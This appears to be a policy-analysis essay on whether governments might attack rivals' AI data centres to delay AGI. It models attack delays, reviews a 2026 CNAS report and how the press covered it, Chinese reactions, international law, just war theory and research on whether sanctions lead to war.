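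Most projects need more compute than their country has today, so an attack delays them less. If a project needs *m* times today's level, the attack delays it by *T* × log₂(1 + *f*/*m*) months. The table uses a doubling time (*T*) of 10 months, slightly longer than the nine months that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers.

| Compute the project needs | Wait without an attack | Delay if 50% is destroyed | Delay if 90% is destroyed |
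|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | none | 5.8 months | 9.3 months |
| Twice today's level | 10 months | 3.2 months | 5.4 months |
| Four times | 20 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 months |
| Sixteen times | 40 months | 0.4 months | 0.8 months |

A country that needs four times its present compute would take 20 months to get it without an attack. If an attack took out nine-tenths of its chips, it would take about 23 months. The delay is only about three months because the lost chips would by then have been less than a quarter of the country's total.

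The delay is much longer if the attacker also cuts off most new chips. Suppose the attack destroys 90 per cent of existing compute and every later addition is cut to a tenth of what the country had planned. Its compute then stays at a tenth of the planned amount, and catching up takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. At 10 months per doubling, that is a delay of 33 months, whether the project needs today's level of compute or sixteen times as much. Destroying the same clusters without restricting the supply of new chips delays the project by at most nine months.

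This calculation counts only chips. The model's results differ from the table's partly because the model also includes algorithmic progress, which slows when developers lose compute.

### Pooling the chips that survive

After an attack on its data centres, a government would probably reallocate the surviving chips. It could take them from other companies and give them to its leading AI project, as the White House plans to do in *AI 2027* if the US lead is in danger. Under the model's assumptions, the project would receive 90 per cent of the country's surviving compute and of everything added later, and would use all of it for research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. A minimal attack can even leave the leading project with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

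In an invented example, a country has 100 units of compute, and its leading developer owns 25. An attack destroys half of the country's compute, including half of the developer's, so 50 units remain and the developer has 12.5. The government then gives the developer 90 per cent of the remaining compute. The developer now has 45 units, nearly twice what it had before the attack. The attacker would have to destroy more than 72 per cent of the country's compute to leave the developer with less than it started with.

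If a government pooled the nation's chips for its leading AI laboratory, banks, hospitals and other companies would lose chips they relied on. A government might have done this even without an attack, in which case the attack would not be the cause of the laboratory's extra computing power. But an attack would remove much of the political resistance to pooling. A blockade or limited raid intended to slow the other side's leading laboratory could therefore persuade its government to give that laboratory the nation's chips.

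### The problem of timing

Attacks on the chip supply work best early. If a rival still needs four times its present compute, cutting the rate at which it adds compute to a tenth delays it by about 30 months, even if its existing clusters are left alone. If it needs only 10 per cent more, the same cut delays it by less than nine months, because most of the chips it needs are already running. An early attacker would also have fewer sites to hit, since the rival would have built less.

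At that stage, however, there would be very little evidence that an attack was necessary. The rival would have no dangerous system, and its engineers might be years from building one or might never succeed. An attack would be preventive, based on a forecast that experts disagree about. Convincing evidence would probably arrive only when AI systems had begun to do things that frightened people. By then the rival would own most of the chips it needed, so the attacker would have to hit the clusters themselves, in the rival's territory.

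The model's author expects that a serious attempt would involve several dozen sites, counting both clusters and the supply chain. Destroying that many sites in a nuclear-armed country while keeping the war limited would be extremely difficult. It would be hardest for China, which would have more targets to hit and whose armed forces are less able to fight far from home. China also depends partly on imported Nvidia chips, so attacking the supply chain that serves American companies would damage its own AI industry.

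The delays might also be less useful than they look. An attacker may want to give researchers time to make AI safer, but the victim would probably move its AI work to secret, protected sites under military control and concentrate on weapons. A year of this could leave both countries in more danger than before.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimated delay of one to five years assumes that the attacks hit their targets and that the defender keeps building as planned, so it is not a forecast. Investors and insurers might refuse to pay for new data centres after seeing the old ones bombed, and the delay would be longer if governments did not replace that money. The model uses sparse data on Chinese compute, and it does not estimate the harm from retaliation or the effect of killing or scattering the engineers. It also does not cover cyber sabotage, the method that MAIM's proponents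 prefer. The author thinks that milder measures such as cyberattacks or sanctions might still deter a rival, but that nobody knows how well they would work.

The model assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14 per cent to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, because the United States will by then have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access. It therefore describes an attack made while chip controls still restrain China, whereas the fallback claim is about attacks made after those controls have failed.

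An attack on training clusters would work better alongside effective chip controls than as a substitute for them, because a rival that can still get chips recovers sooner. In the arithmetic above, a country that loses 90 per cent of its compute needs 33 months to recover if only a tenth of its planned chips arrive. If it can smuggle, buy or make half of them, it recovers in about 15 months, and if it can get them all, in about nine.

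## August and September 2026: a Washington think tank's call to plan for intervention, and China's reaction

Attacks on a rival's chip supply work best when there is least evidence that they are necessary, so a government considering one has to decide in advance what evidence would be enough. Jacob Stokes urged Washington to start working on that problem in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that has advised American officials on defence and China since 2007. Stokes is deputy director of its Indo-Pacific security programme and worked on national security in the Obama administration.

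One of his nine recommendations is that officials run an exercise to work out under what circumstances and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. By 11 September, headlines in English, German and Chinese described him as proposing to attack China's data centres.

### What Stokes thinks AGI would change

Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will arrive, and asks how it would affect the balance of power between the United States and China. He considers five possible effects. AGI could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the information people see around the world, produce new military capabilities, escape human control on a large scale, or cause political changes as a result of these other effects.

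Stokes thinks none of these would automatically make a country dominant. AGI would have to do particular valuable jobs cheaply enough to be worth using, and a country might sometimes be unable to turn its abilities into power at all. This puts him closer to Fearon, who doubted that AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another, than to Hendrycks and colleagues, who feared that superintelligence would leave other countries at the leader's mercy.

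It also weakens the case for the most violent option he wants officials to study because, as Burdette and Demelash argued, a country that is behind has less reason to attack if AGI's effects come slowly.

Stokes is also unsure how hard China is trying. He considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mixture of them. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

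### Four phases of AGI's arrival

Stokes divides the future competition into four phases, because the choices and risks would change as each country got closer to AGI:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One country has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both countries have AGI.

An intervention to stop China from developing AGI would have to come in one of the first two phases. The second is more likely, because a project years from success alarms fewer people. Another recommendation is that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first.

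Stokes acknowledges that the phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders cannot observe it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone planning a preventive attack. Officials who thought China was about to achieve AGI might bomb a project that was making no progress. They might also act too late and destroy a data centre after its owners had copied the finished system to other sites. Stokes therefore wants the government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

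He returned to the subject at an online event on 3 September. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

They would need a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one in ten of the Chinese clusters that worry American analysts is close to producing AGI, and that the analysts flag 80 per cent of these dangerous clusters but also 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 clusters, they would flag 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, so only 8 of their 26 alarms, or 31 per cent, would be correct. For 80 per cent of alarms to be correct, the analysts would have to cut their rate of false alarms from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. Stokes's doubts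 about China's commitment to AGI are a reason to start from a low figure like one in ten.

### Diplomacy, theft, sabotage and bombing

Stokes wants the government to consider whether diplomatic, espionage, cyber or kinetic measures could prevent China from reaching AGI first. These options resemble the escalation ladder in the MAIM proposal, except that they include diplomacy. He also recommends diplomatic channels on AI with both China and American allies, with AGI on the agenda.

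Spies could find out how close China was and, if it succeeded, steal what it had built. Stokes argues that theft would be justified "legally and normatively" because China has, according to American accusations, long stolen American intellectual property. But he also warns that American intelligence agencies have for decades not been organised to collect technological secrets. His argument for theft, even if sound, does not extend to bombing, since China has not bombed American data centres. A strike could also destroy the system that the spies were trying to copy.

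*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the term fits whichever country is behind. If the United States were ahead, American laboratories would have to expect similar sabotage attempts from China.

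Stokes thinks cyberattacks of this kind "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". But a government that lost what it regarded as the world's most valuable technology could respond far more violently than governments have to past hacking.

The last option is bombing. If China is close to AGI or has achieved it, Stokes wants the US government to consider strikes on the data centres that train and run the system, including preventive strikes before the system is finished. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons. He notes that non-nuclear munitions can destroy a data centre, and Iran's attacks in March had already shown that drones can badly damage one.

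Stokes says that a strike would cross "a major threshold" in relations between the two countries and that officials must weigh the risk of a general war. President Harry Truman set a precedent for refusing to cross that threshold during the Korean War, when he rejected General Douglas MacArthur's requests to bomb bases in Manchuria, although American and Chinese troops were already fighting each other in Korea and China had no nuclear weapons.

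### The place of compute denial

Stokes's second recommendation is to ensure that American resources and technology do not aid China's AI development. This covers chip controls, and the wording is broad enough to include investment and access to American models. His third and fourth recommendations concern the diplomatic channels and the system for tracking progress towards AGI, and his fifth is the scenario exercise.

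Stokes lists denying China technology and running the exercise as separate tasks for the government to start on now, and makes neither depend on the failure of the other. The four items could be read as a sequence in which the United States denies China technology, then talks, then watches, and intervenes as a fallback, but the recommendations are not arranged in order of escalation. They begin with balancing short-term and long-term investments in AI and end with programmes to protect society from AGI's effects.

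The event that would prompt an intervention is also different. Stokes has in mind a China that is close to AGI, perhaps because of a "surprise technological breakthrough", and he points to Chinese progress in robotics and other AI that operates in the physical world. China could make such a breakthrough while chip controls were working as intended, and the controls could collapse without bringing China anywhere near AGI.

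The exercise could still support the fallback claim. Its participants might conclude that the United States should intervene only after export controls had failed, or that it should never use force. Earlier exercises have not settled the question, since the Two Moonshots scenario run by Predd and colleagues gives little evidence about whether officials would choose an attack.

Stokes's colleagues at CNAS have dealt more directly with gaps in the export controls, and they recommend better controls. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter published on 2 September, presents his report alongside their work. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie want Washington to concentrate on chipmaking machines, because withholding them limits what China can make for years, while chip controls restrict what it can buy today. Egan and James Sanders argue that selling H200 chips to China threatens one of America's main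 advantages in AI. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum treat distillation as a way round the chip controls and propose steps to detect and deter it.

In a report called *Red Lines*, Remler goes further and advises policymakers to stop thinking in terms of an "AI race" and to measure the dangers of Chinese AI in absolute terms. On that view, a strike to keep China from finishing first would leave much of the danger in place, because Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download, and bombing a training cluster would not remove the copies.

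### How a study became a call to bomb

The South China Morning Post's headline, "US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first", was fairly close to what Stokes had written. Wilkins also kept "consider" in his headline, but his opening sentence credited Stokes with the idea to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens".

A week later, coverage had dropped even the word "consider". WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) described the proposal to German readers as a call for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. The headline of *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed that call to a "Former Obama Admin Official", which made a think-tank researcher sound more like a voice of government, although Obama had left office more than nine years earlier.

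The AI incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also covered the story. Its entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary that describes CNAS's report as "suggesting" strikes. The entry does note that no incident had occurred.

Stokes discussed strikes for a world in which China had reached AGI or was on the verge of it, but the later headlines also left out that condition. Their readers would think he wanted to bomb the data centres China was running in September 2026. Wilkins also wrongly wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, when Stokes says he makes no judgement about whether it will emerge.

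Two Chinese news outlets changed the meaning of what they reported. At the September event, Stokes had said that policymakers should start from the nature of AI technology and work out what it means for policy, as their predecessors had done with nuclear weapons. Guancha, a nationalist news site based in Shanghai, reported that he had compared the proposed strikes themselves to the way earlier policymakers came to understand nuclear weapons. The recommendation for the agencies was to find out what intelligence they needed to justify strikes, but Kankan News, another Shanghai outlet, reported it as the intelligence they needed to carry them out.

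Stokes did include preventive strikes on a nuclear power among the measures the US government should consider, so the journalists had a basis for their story. Governments do not study every imaginable attack, and recommending that they study one suggests that it might sometimes be right. Critics can fairly say that he gave the option a place in normal planning, but the headlines wrongly accused him of having already chosen it.

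### Hartung's objection

William Hartung studies arms policy for a Washington non-profit, the Project on Government Oversight. He told the South China Morning Post that strikes on Chinese data centres could start a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. He said attacking them because of how China "might or might not" use them would be "the height of recklessness".

Stokes and Hartung agree about the danger of war but disagree about whether any evidence about a data centre's future use could justify risking one. Hartung's objection is strongest against a strike in the first phase, when nobody can know what a cluster will produce. It is weaker if officials have good evidence that a system is nearly finished and dangerous, though even then bombing might not remove the danger.

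Hartung was criticising strikes, and he might object less to an exercise. If the participants took the risk of nuclear war seriously, they could well reach his conclusion, and a president who had seen a strike fail in an exercise might be less likely to order one in a panic. But planning could also make the option familiar, and agencies that had spent years selecting targets could become more willing to recommend hitting them.

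### Hu Xijin and the threat of retaliation

The most detailed Chinese reply came on 4 September from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party. In a commentary for the Phoenix news site, Hu (2026) wrote that China should treat a military strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation.

Hu thought it would be a mistake to dismiss Stokes as one man with a wild idea. American researchers often move between think tanks and government, so Stokes could return to office. Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later served as the White House's Indo-Pacific coordinator. Hu also argued that Washington was already using force and pressure for economic ends, citing its military action in Venezuela and its pressure on Panama to take canal ports away from a Hong Kong company.

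Hu then said an attack on China would become possible only if other methods failed to stop it from overtaking the United States in more and more fields, Washington thought it could hit the data centres, and Washington expected China not to strike back in kind. This is a version of the fallback claim from someone on the side that would be attacked. However, Hu was thinking of American pressure in general and did not mention chip controls as the measure that would have to fail first.

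Hu's recommendations are meant to remove the last of those conditions. He wants China to first hit American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region. He also calls for attacks on targets in the United States itself, and suggests using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. That would be extremely dangerous because, as Delaney had warned, Washington might mistake the missile for a nuclear one.

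Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible. The Pentagon expected China to pass that number by 2030, and he hoped it would do so sooner. He had often called for this before, so Stokes's report gave him a new occasion to make the argument but did not change his mind. Still, his response shows that even a public proposal to study such attacks can help people in the other country who want more weapons.

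Hu said he hoped to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. He wrote as a retired journalist with a large following, and he pointed out that officials in both countries avoid discussing such a showdown openly, so his threats are not a statement of what Beijing would do. They do make it harder to assume that China would let a strike pass without retaliating, because the government would face a public that commentators like Hu had told to expect retaliation.

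### Other Chinese commentary

Guancha made a calmer argument under a headline announcing that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. It conceded that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, but complained that open discussion of such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It accused Stokes of using a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, and wrote that technological competition is no grounds for war. It also restated China's official position that AI should serve people, that humans must keep control of its military uses, and that countries should not weaponise technology or use it as a reason to form rival blocs.

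Kankan News interviewed Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, under a headline that attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety. That explanation is flattering to China and fits only part of what Stokes wrote. American models were still months ahead when he published, and he was asking what to do if that changed.

The title of a Taiwanese account, 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), more accurately described bombing China's AI data centres as an option the think tank had listed. The article expressed less concern about the speed of AI progress than about the risk that the two countries would come to see each other as enemies to be contained, and that one would misjudge the other's progress and turn a technological contest into a military crisis.

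### The talks planned for September

Trump and Xi had discussed safeguards for AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Before that meeting, Stokes and Remler had argued that Trump should raise military AI with Xi, because the two countries could agree on measures to prevent accidents without unrealistic limits on military technology. In early September, according to Reuters reporting cited by 愛傳媒, the governments were preparing to hold their first formal talks on AI safety in the middle of the month. The talks were to cover AI-directed cyberattacks, among other subjects, and to prepare for a meeting between the presidents expected on 24 September.

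愛傳媒 saw a contradiction between these talks and the discussion of military intervention, but governments often negotiate with countries they also plan to fight. Sharing information is the harder problem. Talks about AGI would be more useful if each side disclosed how far its projects had got and where it was running them, but a Chinese official who had read about Stokes's exercise would know that American planners needed the same information to choose targets.

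Stokes said on 3 September that, at best, both sides would find the talks "constructive". The two governments held talks on AI that month, but they had still not settled their dispute over chips when Trump and Xi met in November.

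## Whether chip controls make attacks more likely to be considered legitimate

Stokes listed export controls and a study of possible strikes among his recommendations, but he did not use one to justify the other. The table compares his report with six earlier texts.

| Text | Role of chip controls | When an attack comes in | Who authorises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Track every AI chip sold, to enforce a worldwide halt | When a country builds a forbidden cluster | The states enforcing the halt |
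| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Help to preserve the American lead, but not enough alone | No stated trigger; he expects rivals to be tempted and wants sabotage prepared | The US government, by implication |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Keep chips from terrorists and pariah states; support competitiveness | When a rival makes a bid for dominance | Each state for itself |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Slow China down, before and after sabotage begins | Cyberattacks follow a theft; strikes remain a plan | The US president |
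| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Deny chips to countries outside a treaty | When diplomacy and sanctions fail to stop forbidden work | Treaty members, separately or together |
| Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, 2025 | Make access to chips depend on safety standards | When an AI system poses a clear and imminent threat | A coalition |
| Stokes, for CNAS, 2026 | Keep American technology from helping China | Possibly when China is close to AGI; officials should study the question | The US government |

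Yudkowsky, Scher and colleagues, and Brundage treat chip controls and force as parts of one system. They would use force against a country that broke a rule meant for everyone. The other writers are mostly concerned with what a rival is about to build. None of the writers in the table argues that a government may attack because its export controls have failed, or that the public would accept an attack for that reason. The claim that having chip controls makes people more likely to consider later attacks legitimate therefore needs support from elsewhere.

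Chip controls make an attack seem more legitimate only if people accept it more readily than they would have if the chip trade had stayed open, and nobody can observe both cases. If a government restricted chips and later bombed a data centre with broad public support, fear of the rival's AI could explain both the restrictions and the support.

### How controls could change what people accept

After years of official warnings about China's access to advanced chips, an official proposing to disable a large Chinese cluster would no longer have to start by explaining why the cluster mattered.

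But officials can also contradict the warnings, as President Trump did when he let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a share of the revenue. The effect of failed controls on public opinion therefore depends on how they fail. Smuggling does not contradict the warnings, and may strengthen them by making the rival look like a cheat, whereas relaxing the rules undermines them.

Controls may also let leaders say that they tried something milder first. In *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, a dissertation on sanctions and armed conflict, Venteicher (2009) discusses the sanctions imposed on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. He considers it debatable whether Western officials expected the sanctions to work or thought they needed them to justify the war that followed. Governments have imposed sanctions on Iraq and Iran and later struck both countries, but this does not show that the sanctions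 made the strikes acceptable.

Political scientists disagree about whether governments use sanctions and force together, as complements, or use one instead of the other, as substitutes. If chip controls are a substitute, they make an attack less likely. A president under pressure to act on Chinese AI can announce a stricter rule, which may ease the pressure for anything harsher. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), which funds research on violence, attributes the popularity of sanctions partly to the public's low tolerance for casualties. *Substitute to War* (Lawniczak, 2023) observes that governments often try sanctions first, to avert a war or as an alternative to one, even though sanctions have a poor record. When chip controls leaked in 2025 and 2026, Washington mostly responded with more rules and prosecutions, which is more consistent with substitution than with a steady move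 towards force.

Chip controls could also change how people think about the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues model their proposals on the rules for fissile material and chemical weapons ingredients. They even want governments to verify that owners have taken obsolete AI chips out of use. Anyone who accepts that comparison may see a data centre full of smuggled chips as similar to a secret weapons plant, which states have bombed in the past.

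The comparison with nuclear technology fails because AI's civilian uses are hard to separate from its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe, while the civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often identical. The same chips can run an army's planning software and a hospital's scanners. Governments also restrict exports of machine tools and lasers, but few people think this entitles those governments to bomb a factory that has obtained some. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for four decades without regarding Soviet computer centres as acceptable targets in peacetime. Fear of nuclear war may explain their restraint, but that fear would also apply to China.

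Finally, a government that enforces chip controls has to build up the offices and intelligence to track who owns large numbers of chips, where those chips are and how fast a rival is adding more. Military planners would want much the same information. Having it makes an attack more feasible rather than more legitimate, but officials who have spent years monitoring a cluster may find it easier to imagine disabling it.

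Better information could also have the opposite effect. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the same collection that the main danger is a long period before AGI when governments are unsure of one another's abilities and intentions. If she is right, officials who track chips well could prevent an attack by showing that a suspected project is harmless. In 2025, however, American officials knew too little about exported chips for that information to do much to strengthen or weaken the case for an attack.

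### What the law allows

The Security Council can authorise force that the UN Charter otherwise bans, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so neither could get permission to attack the other. The other exception is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

Lawyers who argue that self-defence covers imminent attacks often cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An attack to stop a training run that lasts for months would be hard to justify under this standard, because the attacker would have time to deliberate.

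Some American and British lawyers prefer a looser test, under which a state may strike first if it is facing its last realistic chance to prevent an attack. Someone who believed no defence would work against superintelligence could argue that the last chance comes before a rival finishes its system. This is probably the best legal argument for attacking a training cluster. But lawyers who use the test normally also want evidence that the other side has committed itself to an attack, and proof that China was about to complete a powerful AI system would not show that China had made such a commitment.

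In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded that a state with good evidence for preventive action against a serious but not yet imminent danger should take that evidence to the Security Council. A permanent member can veto any action against itself. The panel still rejected the idea that states could then act alone, because a right that one state claimed would be open to all of them. China could use an American argument for preventive strikes to justify bombing data centres in Texas.

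Force in self-defence must be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not be enough, and a government could cite failed chip export controls as evidence of that. But the state must also face an armed attack, and showing necessity does not remove that requirement.

The Charter also forbids threats of force. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would be unlawful. A threat to retaliate can be lawful as self-defence, but under MAIM a state threatens to act first. A published escalation ladder would require the state to announce that it may use missiles, and that announcement alone may break the Charter.

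### Sabotage, embargoes and the line between them

Most governments treat a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects resemble those of a physical attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide that legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, takes the same approach. The experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force because it damaged centrifuges, but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

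An operation that destroyed thousands of AI chips would probably count as force by this standard. Lawyers would find it harder to classify one that set the developer back three months by spoiling a training run but left the equipment intact. France has said that an operation without physical effects might count as force, while many other governments have been more cautious. Even an operation that falls short of force may violate the victim's sovereignty or the rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

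The classification affects how the victim may respond. In the usual view, only an armed attack, meaning a grave use of force, entitles a state to respond with force. But the United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can give a state that right. By that standard, China could claim a right to respond with force if American sabotage destroyed its chips.

Lawyers call a government's refusal to sell chips retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal duty. When states drafted the UN Charter in 1945, they rejected Brazil's proposal to forbid economic coercion as well as force. The International Court of Justice applied this distinction in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. It held that the United States had used force unlawfully by laying mines in Nicaraguan waters, among other acts. But it did not regard the American trade embargo and aid cuts as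 a breach of the general rule against intervention, although it found that the embargo violated a commercial treaty between the two countries.

Attacks and export controls are subject to different legal duties. Every state must refrain from destroying other states' property, even if it has signed no treaty saying so, but it must trade only if it has agreed to. China based its 2022 complaint at the World Trade Organization on such agreements, and winning would entitle it to at most a trade remedy.

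Chip smuggling doesn't give the United States a right to attack either. A smuggler may go to prison for breaking American export rules, but China never agreed to do without the chips. If a Chinese company builds a cluster from smuggled chips, that doesn't mean China has broken a promise to the United States, let alone attacked it. MIRI's draft treaty would change this only for its members, who would have accepted limits on their chips and, arguably, the measures for enforcing them.

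### Last resort

Just war theory is a long tradition of moral argument about when a state may fight. Under this theory, a war must have a just cause, a proper authority, the right intention, a reasonable chance of success and harm in proportion to the good achieved. It must also be a last resort. This last condition gives the expectation claim most of its moral appeal, because a government that has tried and failed to keep chips from a rival seems to have one fewer peaceful option.

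Philosophers seldom read the "last" in "last resort" literally. The American philosopher Michael Walzer has pointed out that a government can always try something else, or try the same thing again, before it fights. A more workable version requires the government to try each alternative that has a realistic chance of averting the danger, or to have a good reason for rejecting it. The condition is necessary because, if a milder measure would have worked, the attacker killed people needlessly.

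Running out of peaceful options, such as chip controls, is not enough to make an attack legitimate, because a government may be seeking something it has no right to take by force. For example, a country may not bomb its neighbour's factories just because tariffs, subsidies and diplomacy have failed to stop the neighbour's economy from overtaking its own. An attack on a training cluster would also need a just cause, such as strong evidence of a coming catastrophe, and a reasonable prospect of preventing it without causing something worse.

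Chip controls are also rather poor evidence that an attack is a government's last resort. Sanctions usually come with a demand, and the target can end them by complying. Sullivan's aim was "as large of a lead as possible", which gave China no way to get the controls lifted, so China has not refused an offer. To show that it had exhausted peaceful means, a government would have to ask for something specific, such as inspections or limits on training runs, and offer something in return. It would also have to explain why it could not protect itself by making its society and industry more resilient.

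A rule that treated failed chip controls as permission to attack would create a bad incentive. A government that already wanted to attack could impose controls it expected to fail, then cite their failure as justification. Moral judgements about whether an attack was a last resort therefore have to consider whether the government tried in good faith to make the controls work, not only whether it imposed them.

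### Do sanctions lead to war?

There are too few cases to study whether chip controls lead to attacks on data centres. The closest research is on economic sanctions and military conflict. In *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, Lektzian and Sprecher (2007) found that countries were significantly more likely to use military force after sanctions, especially when a democracy had imposed them. According to Venteicher, their data ran from 1948 to 1998.

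Their explanation is that democratic leaders who impose sanctions in public will look weak to voters if they back down, so they have partly committed themselves to going further. These leaders are also under pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own country little, which may lead the target to conclude that they are not serious. If the target then holds out, the two sides may end up in a fight that neither wanted.

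Venteicher accepts the link but objects to this explanation. He argues that Lektzian and Sprecher treat sanctions as a sign of determination and then assume that targets read them as a sign of weakness. He also criticises them for leaving out threats of sanctions. In his data, which begin in 1971, about 23 per cent of these threats succeeded without further action. The targets most willing to give way therefore tend to do so before sanctions begin, and researchers who study only imposed sanctions are left with unusually stubborn targets. Disputes with those targets might have been more likely to end in force even without sanctions.

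Venteicher proposes that a government starts with the measure that burdens it least and moves to more burdensome ones if it cares enough about the issue. To test this, he linked records of sanctions to records of militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. He counted a dispute as following a sanction if it involved the same two states and began within a year of the sanction.

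| | 1971–1989 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 198 | 441 |
| Share followed by a militarised dispute | 47% | 21% |
| Militarised disputes | 598 | 317 |
| Share preceded by a sanction | 10% | 40% |

The share of sanctions followed by a dispute is the relevant figure for judging whether a sanction is likely to lead to force, and it fell by more than half. The share of disputes preceded by a sanction rose fourfold, which Venteicher takes as evidence that states had begun to use sanctions as a step before force. But governments were also imposing sanctions almost four times as often each year, so more disputes would have been preceded by a sanction even if the two were unrelated. Across the whole period, 183 of 639 sanctions, or 29 per cent, were followed by a dispute.

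Venteicher also compared pairs of states year by year, allowing for differences in distance, military power, democracy and other factors. His estimate for 1990 to 2000 implies that a sanction raised the odds of a dispute by about 30 per cent. A dispute began in fewer than one in a hundred of these yearly observations, so the increase is small in absolute terms. When he looked only at the United States, the odds were nearly three times as high after a sanction. This is more worrying for chip controls, although the count still includes disputes in which nobody fired a shot.

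Earlier studies disagreed about whether sanctions make conflict more or less likely. Venteicher reports that Morgan and Schwebach (1997) found slightly less conflict where states had imposed sanctions, but the result could have been due to chance. A large gap in military power reduced conflict more clearly, probably because the weaker side gave way.

The order of events can be uncertain too. The United States began supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua in 1981 and mined the country's harbours in 1984, but did not impose its full trade embargo until 1985. Venteicher presents this policy as a gradual progression from economic pressure to military support for the Contras. The expectation claim assumes that economic measures prepare people for sabotage, but in Nicaragua sabotage came before the most severe economic measure.

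### Grave disputes as a common cause

A serious dispute can lead a government first to impose sanctions and then to use force, even if the sanctions have no effect on the decision to fight. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, 100 serious and 900 mild, and governments impose sanctions in 50 of the serious ones and 100 of the mild ones. Governments use force in 20 per cent of serious disputes and 1 per cent of mild ones, with or without sanctions. Force would then follow in about 7 per cent of disputes with sanctions and 2 per cent of those without, even though the sanctions had no effect.

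Force is the outcome in 11 of the 150 disputes with sanctions (10 grave and 1 mild), or about 7 per cent, and in 18 of the 850 without sanctions (10 grave and 8 mild), or about 2 per cent. A researcher who could not tell grave disputes from mild ones would find force more than three times as common after sanctions, even though sanctions have no effect in this example.

Real data show signs of the same problem. Venteicher found 73 cases in which a government threatened sanctions, imposed them and then entered a militarised dispute. The government was strongly committed to its demand in 46 of these cases, moderately in 27 and weakly in none. This supports his theory, but it also suggests that governments moved towards force because the issue mattered to them, rather than because they had imposed sanctions. Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, uses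 a game-theoretic model to argue that states which expect frequent conflict with a rival are more willing to use economic coercion against it. Washington's fear of China could similarly explain both chip controls and any later interest in sabotage.

Even if the average effect is real, it might not apply to China. *Instrument Choice and the Effectiveness of International Sanctions* examines how governments choose between military action, trade sanctions and financial sanctions. It finds that governments are less likely to use force against an economically healthy and politically stable country than against a more vulnerable one. China is much stronger than most countries that have faced sanctions, and it has nuclear weapons.

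The country under sanctions may also be the one that attacks. Lawniczak writes that American-led sanctions cut Japan's trade by 20 to 25 per cent within 18 months, and that most historians think they contributed to its decision to attack across the Pacific in 1941. North Korea said in 2009 that it would treat further sanctions as a declaration of war, though it did not act on the threat. If chip controls similarly led China to start a war, for example by seizing Taiwan, the controls would not have made an American attack on Chinese clusters any more legitimate.

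The research closest to the expectation claim is *Sanctioning violence* (2011), which uses data on pairs of states from 1914 to 2000. It finds that a country under sanctions from one state is more likely to face a militarised dispute started by another, particularly if a large democracy imposed the sanctions. It argues that sanctions weaken inhibitions against using violence towards their target. The sanctioning state's determination cannot easily explain this result, since a different state starts the dispute.

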